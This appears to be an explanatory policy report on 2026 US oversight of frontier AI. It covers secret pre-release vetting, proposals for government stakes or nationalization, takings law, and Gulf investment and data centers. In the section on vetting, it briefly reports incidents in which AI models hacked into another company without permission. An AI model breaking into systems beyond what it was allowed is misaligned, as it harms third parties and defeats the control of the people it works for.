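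The denial could be legally accurate, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But it's less convincing as a claim that OpenAI was free to refuse. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic had refused a similar request a few weeks earlier, and the Commerce Department then ordered it to comply.

### The clearinghouse

In mid-July the administration also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The June executive order had requested it, and the Treasury was to set it up with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Companies could choose whether to join. When several organizations scan the same program with powerful models, they may report the same flaw many times and overwhelm the program's maintainers. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that the flaws are real and decides which ones need patches first.

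That service is useful, and it doesn't require anyone to control who uses a model. But one of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could have new models. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse doesn't grant that power. Its section on model review does let the government help choose trusted partners, but only in collaboration with the developer. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, writes that Gold Eagle looks for flaws in software, while the review framework determines which models need examination.

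### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said various smaller companies also attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers, so the smaller companies that attended may have been exceptions.

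Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from the June order and anonymous sources, and companies outside the process cannot check it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the framework covers the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempts open-weight models. Judging by the order, the framework also has rules to protect the secrets of companies that submit models.

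The government has also published less about its own tests. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. Under the order, the NSA, which works largely in secret, decides which models need review.

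Allied governments don't know whether they can still examine American models before release, as the British government did with Fable 5. Under the order, the US government gets access first, then the trusted partners. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't answer. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the limits on sharing models with other governments as unknown.

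In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Trump instead met with technology executives at the end of that month. At the meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to monitor their models, accept independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no means of enforcing it and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

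As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, although bills in Congress would change this. The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in October, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. The leading American developers have all released stronger models since the summer. They do not legally need permission to do so, but they know that the Commerce Department could send any of them a letter like the one Anthropic received.

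### What vetting can prevent

A developer earns money from releasing a model, but a mistake may harm hospitals and banks that have never dealt with the developer. This gives the government good reason to examine the model before its release. The government also knows things that companies don't, such as which flaws foreign spies are already using. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump's system, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, also thinks the action may have reflected a real security concern, and in *The Anthropic episode* he warns Europeans against reading it as an attack on them.

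Events in July strengthened the case for outside testing. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents of its own. But the test in the June order measures a model's cyber abilities, not whether the model will use them without permission. It also doesn't cover biological weapons, so a model could fall outside the review and still worry Amodei.

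The reported exemption for open-weight models leaves a larger gap. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had results close to those of Fable and GPT-5.6, and Sacks complained that America would lose the race if it "bogged down" its own companies. The government can't make a Chinese developer wait 30 days. With open models only three or four months behind, a 30-day review might give defenders four months to prepare instead of three. The extra month is worth having if they use it to repair important systems, but the review can't keep the ability away from attackers for long.

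### What secrecy allows

The Center for American Progress gives examples of how an administration could abuse the system. The administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other party's. It could delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Or it could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before release. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that any of them happened. But outsiders would have difficulty detecting such abuses because they don't know the criteria or the list of partners.

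The Pentagon dispute helps explain suspicion about the Mythos directive. Hegseth celebrated the directive and said it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans at first to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to limit GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that the directive was purely a vendetta. Anthropic was given an order rather than a request, but this could be because it had already refused a request.

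Large developers can also benefit from secret rules. They have lawyers in Washington, and officials brief them in person, while a small company may not know whether its next model needs a review. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, published *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He praised the rejection of mandatory licensing but feared that classified tests could still favor established companies and give future administrations too much leverage.

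### Pressure or a license

Some critics of the informal system would prefer a licensing law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the June order already contains the hardest part of such a law, a government test for whether a model has become dangerous. A law could add the protections the order lacks.

| | Informal pressure in 2026 | A licensing law with published tests and appeals |
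|---|---|---|
| Which models need review | The NSA decides with a classified test | Regulations set a public threshold |
| What a model must pass | Unknown to outsiders | A public standard, though the test questions could stay secret |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 days under the order, with no limit in it on other action | A fixed deadline |
| If the developer refuses | Officials may turn to other powers | Penalties set by law |
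| How to challenge a decision | The order gives companies no enforceable rights | Written reasons and an independent judge |

The government could publish the threshold, the deadline and the number of refusals without harming national security. Publishing the exact tests, however, could help a developer train a model to pass them, or teach an attacker something. A judge could examine any classified evidence in private.

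A licensing law also has drawbacks. Congress is slow, and a threshold that makes sense this year may be useless the next. Small developers would have to pay for the paperwork. A licensing law would also give the government a firm legal right to refuse a release, which it lacks under the June order, and a hostile administration could abuse that right too. Companies would be better protected only if judges were willing to question national security claims, and the D.C. Circuit's majority in the Pentagon case was reluctant to do so.

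An appeal would also have to be fast. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, which is longer than a leading model usually stays ahead of its competitors, so a company that won after that long could find that few people still wanted its model. The law could instead let the government block a release for a few weeks on its own authority, then require it to persuade a judge to extend the block. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar system, with a temporary power to restrict models, mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the president.

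## Government ownership: from a 5% stake to nationalization

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake. At the time, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the White House's request. Two weeks before the report, a senator had introduced a bill for the government to take 50% of every large American AI company, and some commentators wanted full nationalization.

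Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Anthropic's issued shares were worth $1.1 trillion at its listing price in November. The values below use these figures.

| Proposal | Stake | Value at OpenAI | Value at Anthropic | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | $42.6 billion | $55 billion | Very little |
| President Trump's remarks | No figure given | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
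| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | $426 billion | $550 billion | Half the board, enough to block decisions |
| Full nationalization | 100% | $852 billion | $1.1 trillion | All decisions |

### OpenAI's offer

Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which first reported the talks in June 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper calling for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, to give every citizen a share in the growth. Its executives have suggested copying the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI wanted the other leading developers to give up 5% as well.

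Divided among about 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is $125 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6. If Anthropic also gave a 5% stake, the payment would rise to about $14. Households would notice the money only if the companies became many times more valuable, as OpenAI expects them to.

If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake by issuing new shares, every existing holding would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, would be giving Americans about $10 billion of a stake worth roughly $200 billion.

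A 5% stake would give the government almost no control over OpenAI. The foundation appoints all the directors, so the government could not appoint one or dismiss Altman. It also could not stop a sale or a change of mission. Forkast, a trade publication, expects the stake to resemble the government's August 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Forkast describes as passive. Delaware law would give the government some protection, because a shareholder of that size can ask to inspect company records and can sue if the directors neglect the company's public purpose.

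The government can already delay OpenAI's models and award it contracts, so the stake would matter mainly by changing officials' incentives. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favor. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The timing makes this plausible, although Altman had raised the idea more than a year before the White House restricted any of OpenAI's models.

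The government got its Intel shares through the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chipmaking. No similar law covers AI developers, so a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced a deal by early December.

Anthropic does not seem to have commented publicly on giving the government a stake. An unnamed source told NOTUS in June that the company was not discussing one, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a similar anonymous denial to Reuters in July. But Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." and investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

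### Trump's "partnership"

On 5 June, the day after the NOTUS report, Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner in the AI companies and that it "would be a beautiful thing". People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Five days later he said the plan would make the public "very rich" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, 2026). He did not say how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights.

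His administration had already invested in at least ten companies. It paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel, which gave it a large economic interest but little control. The shares had roughly quadrupled by June. In May it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). The government also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which it demanded before letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the firm. This share carries special governance rights, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), so it gave the government some control without a large investment.

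Trump's advisers disagreed about where AI shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Lutnick's version would leave more power with the government because officials would manage the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that these discussions came before the export controls on Anthropic.

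Trump had said he would meet the executives the following week, but they had reportedly not received invitations. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had published no details by July. Trump met executives at the end of September, but the commitment they signed was about safety. No federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have followed.

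### Sanders's half

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont and a democratic socialist, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5% annual payout would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

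The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business completely, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The two businesses could not own each other or share directors, so Google apparently couldn't keep DeepMind as a subsidiary. A company that failed to hand over its stock would still owe the stock plus a $1 million penalty, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

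A commission of seven would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for the public to have "equal representation" on each company's board. With half the votes and seats, the commission could block a decision but could not force one through. OpenAI's foundation could no longer choose OpenAI's whole board, and Anthropic's trust could no longer choose most of Anthropic's.

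The yearly payments are harder to explain, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money and unprofitable companies seldom pay dividends. Asked about this, Sanders said the public could not lose, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Fortune, 2026). The public would indeed get the stock without buying it, but that doesn't explain where $350 billion a year would come from. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to raise the cash, its share of the votes would fall below half at the first sale, and after 14 years it would own less than a quarter of the companies.

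The idea has some support on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted a 50% stake and dismissed smaller ones as "tip money". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told *Debatable* that he did not want "big government owning Big Tech" but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund (Chalfant, 2026). But *Fortune* judged the bill unlikely to become law, and it had not passed by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

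### Calls to nationalize everything

Some writers on the left think Sanders asked for too little. Gizmodo would have preferred "straight-up nationalization of the frontier labs", arguing that people trying to get rich will never put the public interest first. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly complain if the public takes over their companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, which few people would leave in private hands.

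Nationalizing AI developers would remove investors' pressure to release models quickly. It would not by itself end the race to build AGI, because the government could own several developers and let them compete, and Chinese developers would continue their work. Merging the nationalized developers into one government-led AGI project would be a further step.

The standard reply is that officials are bad at choosing technologies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets show what works because companies can try different things and fail, while a government owner has to decide in advance which companies and methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His objection is convincing against full nationalization. He also applies it to small stakes, which he calls "soft"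 nationalization, but a passive 5% shareholder doesn't choose which technologies to support.

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at the values above would cost nearly $2 trillion, not counting DeepMind or xAI. Full nationalization remains an idea among commentators. The White House has not adopted it, and the Sanders bill does not include it.

### What the law allows

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property, including shares as well as land, for public use without just compensation. Courts interpret "public use" broadly and usually define just compensation as the market price, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Owners can therefore seldom prevent a seizure that Congress has authorized, and they mostly argue about the price.

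Sanders's bill avoids paying for the stock by calling the transfer a tax, since the government doesn't compensate people for taxes. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge this. They could argue that the government must pay for the stock, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay farmers when it makes them hand over part of their raisin crop. They could also argue that a tax on owning stock is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it falls on income.

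A president acting alone would have a different problem, which is finding the legal authority to seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize property had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. He rejected the argument that Truman could seize the mills as commander in chief.

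Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president defied Congress. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947.

A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would therefore look for a statute that allows it. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses certain military orders. That might conceivably cover a data center, but the act doesn't mention a company's shares. The president would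 also need money from Congress to pay for a trillion-dollar company.

### Seizing two shares

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the government might not need a trillion dollars to seize Anthropic. He starts with a hypothetical company that has 100 million shares, each worth $2 and carrying one vote. The government could take all the shares for $200 million, or it could take 51 million for $102 million and get the same power to replace the board and management, while the other owners kept 49% of the value.

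The discount grows when some shares carry more votes than others. Quillon AI's founders have 52.6% of the votes but only 10% of the stock, so a government that took their shares would control a $100 billion company for about $10 billion, plus any premium a court awarded for control. This assumes the shares keep their ten votes each after the transfer. Many charters cancel the extra votes when such shares change hands, which would leave the government with only 10% of the votes.

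Porcaro imagines the government taking just two Anthropic shares: the trust's, which elects most of the board, and the founders', which has 50.1% of the general vote. Together they control a company that was then seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, but neither carries any right to its profits. If just compensation depended only on rights to profits, the government would owe nothing. Porcaro doesn't go that far, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but he thinks the price could be far below $1.4 trillion.

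A court could reject this reasoning at several points. It might find, under *Youngstown*, that nobody had authorized the seizure. If Congress had authorized it, the judges might still dislike a plan to get a company's most valuable feature for almost nothing. Buyers often pay a premium for control. If a court set that premium at 20% of the company's value, the two shares would cost $280 billion.

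The other shareholders would also sue. They could argue that the government had effectively taken their property too, especially if it shut Anthropic down or stopped it from selling its models. Porcaro thinks they would have a weaker case if the business continued much as before. A public benefit corporation may already put its mission ahead of returns, and Anthropic warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. But a judge could decide that accepting this risk from five trustees did not mean accepting it from the government.

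Anthropic's charter might also complicate a seizure. The founders might be able to cancel their share by leaving the company that holds it, though the trust's share would still let the government replace Amodei. But the engineers could resign, as Porcaro notes, and OpenAI's old board found in 2023 that its legal right to dismiss the chief executive was of little use without the staff's support. Porcaro considers a seizure unlikely any time soon. The government would be most tempted to attempt one in an emergency, when judges are also most reluctant to overrule a president.

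### Sharing the money and sharing the control

Sanders argues that the public should share the gains because AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of other people produced, mostly without paying them. If AI also replaces much human work, income will move from workers to shareholders, and owning shares would protect the public. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled. Humanity's accumulated knowledge doesn't belong to the US government, and much of it came from people abroad who would get nothing from Sanders's fund. Still, Sanders's argument is a good reason for the companies to pay somebody, though it can't show that 50% is the right figure.

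The case for democratic control is that people at these companies make decisions that could affect everyone, with almost no accountability. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, favors Sanders's plan because it would give the public a voice alongside private investors. But a government can share in the profits without control, through a tax or non-voting stock, and it can restrict dangerous models by law without owning shares. Supporters of public ownership therefore have to explain why the government should use stock to do both.

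Owning and regulating the same company creates a conflict of interest. If a regulatory delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $850 million, and one that owned half the company would lose $8.5 billion. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned NOTUS that this conflict might make the government less willing to enforce safety rules. Governments already have a milder version of the problem because they tax companies' profits. Sanders's commission would be separate from the regulators, which should help, but his aims still conflict. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, yet people who receive $1,000 a year from AI stocks may vote against anyone who tries.

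Owning part of one developer would also make the government a biased customer. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said companies bidding for defense contracts already complain that officials will favor firms in which the government has a stake. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that the government would be tied to one company when a better one appears. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI proposes, would mostly remove the bias among those companies, but a new competitor would still have to sell to a government that owned part of all its rivals.

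The hardest risk to prevent by design is that an administration would abuse its shares. In August 2025, a group linked to Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president, warned members of Congress that a sovereign wealth fund would backfire under a Democratic president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pence Lobbies Congress Against Trump Proposal in Escalating Feud* (2025). Democrats have the same reason to worry about Trump. Sanders's bill would slow a president by giving Congress the list of commission candidates and the Senate a vote, but a party holding both the White House and Congress could still fill the commission with loyalists. If such a commission had controlled half the seats on Anthropic's board in February 2026, Amodei might have needed its consent to refuse the Pentagon.

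## The Gulf states: capital, chips and exposed data centers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company close to the government of the United Arab Emirates, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It was already an OpenAI shareholder when OpenAI offered the US government a stake in 2026. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX's holdings gave the UAE more private investment in the AI race than any other Gulf state.

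Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX, which the Emirati AI company G42 and the state investment fund Mubadala launched in 2024. He also controls G42, and he is the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president. An American developer that wants money from MGX, a data center from G42 and protection from the Emirati state is therefore dealing with Tahnoon for all three.

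The Gulf states want income from something other than oil and gas. They have a lot of money to invest, empty land and plentiful energy, all of which AI developers need. In exchange they want the best models, the Nvidia chips that run them and a closer relationship with the United States. The Emirates also has a useful location. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) pointed out that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the country, so a data center there could answer users in India or Egypt quickly.

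### What the funds own

MGX closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The table lists the main Gulf investments in the three developers, based on press reports.

| Investor | Developer | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, 2025 |
| MGX | OpenAI | $122 billion round, 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | $30 billion round, February 2026 |
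| MGX | Anthropic | $65 billion round, 2026 |
| MGX | xAI | Last round before xAI merged with SpaceX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | $13 billion round, 2025 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 round |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | December 2024 round |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $20 billion round, February 2026 |

These totals are for whole rounds and are much larger than the Gulf funds' own investments. Several investors, including MGX, led Anthropic's February round, as EnterpriseAM reported, and MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI*. But shortly before the Anthropic deal, MGX was discussing investing only "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). At Anthropic's November listing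 price, a $1 billion holding would have been about 0.09% of the issued shares.

Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Fortune (2026) reported that Humain's stake then became shares in the much larger SpaceX.

There is no public sign that any of these funds has a board seat or a veto at any of the three developers. Ordinary voting shares would also give them little influence, given the foundation's power at OpenAI and the founders' majority at Anthropic.

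A fund without voting rights can still refuse to invest next time. That option gave the Gulf funds more influence while the developers were private and had fewer places to raise tens of billions of dollars. Since its listing, Anthropic has had less reason to worry about offending MGX.

### Amodei's memo

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* published parts of the message. Amodei admitted that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

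His argument was mainly about competition. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion in available capital, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. He feared that Anthropic would fall behind if it refused the money while its competitors accepted it. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as The American Bazaar reported. He wanted narrow, purely financial deals that would give the investors little leverage over the technology.

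Critics noticed the change of tone. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI's arrival. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Anthropic of abandoning its ethics after marketing itself as the ethical choice.

Non-voting investments address only part of this criticism. They make it harder for Abu Dhabi or Doha to direct Anthropic, but the rulers still share in the profits. Amodei openly accepted that drawback, so the disagreement is about whether Anthropic needed the money enough to justify it.

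In late 2026, it seems Anthropic could have managed without a few hundred million dollars from MGX. That was much less clear in July 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of what it is now. The old principle would also be almost impossible to enforce now that Gulf funds can buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange.

### Stargate UAE

The Emirates is also building its own data centers, because owning shares in a developer doesn't give a government any computers. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt data center for OpenAI. It is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building data centers in the United States.

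G42 is funding Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Khazna, a G42 company, is the developer, and Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* also lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Under the May 2025 framework, only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the campus's compute, so an Emirati company can own chips there without being free to decide who uses them.

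| Stage | Power | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 253,000 | Construction finished, testing about to begin |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 2.02 million | Epoch AI expects completion in early 2028 |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | No estimate | Officials are revising the plan |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI, which still put the working capacity at zero in late November. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December that the first two buildings were entering commissioning, the tests that come before normal operation.

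The first phase would have added about 15% to the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The full gigawatt would supply more compute than OpenAI was using in total at that time, although OpenAI's compute is growing quickly. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

### The export licenses

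These data centers need American-designed chips, and the Commerce Department decides whether the chips can be exported to the Emirates. Officials worried that Chinese companies might get the chips or access to them. G42 had past ties to China, and the campus deal was still not final in October 2025 because of such concerns, according to Maccioni.

The first licenses went to American customers. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that Oracle and others could take several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to the Emirates. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both approvals are conditional on security and reporting requirements, and the department will continue monitoring.

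Washington could use the licenses to bargain with both sides, and it didn't have to pay for the chips. Without them, G42 would have paid for empty buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle would have lost capacity they were counting on. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) says the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips and other technology.

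On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up much of this case-by-case control. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a license. American companies on the rule's list, and their subsidiaries, can do the same in the Emirates. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) names OpenAI, Oracle, xAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among them. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a license, although the department promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX.

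A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule would end the administration's internal debate about each license. But the approval of G42 and Core42 lasts only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule's preamble doesn't explain what becoming a US company would involve. Becoming one would presumably put G42 more firmly under American law, even if Tahnoon remained the owner.

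The rule also leaves other export restrictions in place, including those on dangerous uses and users, so the department could still block a particular shipment. Because it can't easily recover chips that have already arrived, it has the most leverage over the next phase of a site. Sites will usually have a next phase, since chips go out of date within a few years.

Denying chips to the Emirates would also hurt the United States. American companies would lose sales, and the Commerce Department says the Emirates has invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy. The department also credited the Emirates with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran that began in February 2026.

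### The stake in the Trump family's company

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump took office in January 2025, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump's three sons are among its founders, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, owns part of it. Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* adds that executives of G42 received seats on World Liberty's board.

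MGX later used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A company that issues such tokens can normally invest the dollars it receives for them and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

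David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, confirmed the sale to the New York Times, as EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* reported. The chip agreement of May 2025 and the later approvals for G42 are also on the public record. Some suspect that the investment helped to buy the approvals, but nobody has published evidence of such a bargain. Trump has repeatedly said that his crypto businesses create no conflicts of interest, according to Weiss (2026).

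The order of events fits the suspicion, but also more ordinary explanations. Humain had no known part in the World Liberty deal, yet it received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 in the same announcement. The Biden administration had already named the Emirates a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024, though it also worried about the chips reaching China. By July 2026, the Emirates had become a wartime ally.

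The July rule treated the Emirates unusually well. It put the country in a group with NATO members and other close allies, but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. The Emirates is the only member outside the international agreements that coordinate export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, connected the rule to the World Liberty stake and called for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

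Even if there was no bargain, the arrangement is a conflict of interest by any normal definition. Tahnoon's companies needed decisions from Trump's government while a Tahnoon company was the largest outside investor in a Trump family business. Officials may have had good reasons to approve the chips, but outsiders now have a harder time believing those reasons.

### The attacks of March 2026

Gulf governments had long presented their countries as safe places to invest. That became harder after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, when Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the Emirates. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's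 Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power. People across the region had trouble with banking, payments, taxi apps and food delivery. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that one can take over if another has a fire or a power cut. But the drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual backup plans. AWS customers with copies of their systems in another cloud region were in a much better position, but they had to arrange those copies themselves.

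AWS warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged". More than six months later, on 11 September, Reuters found that AWS services in the region were still disrupted.

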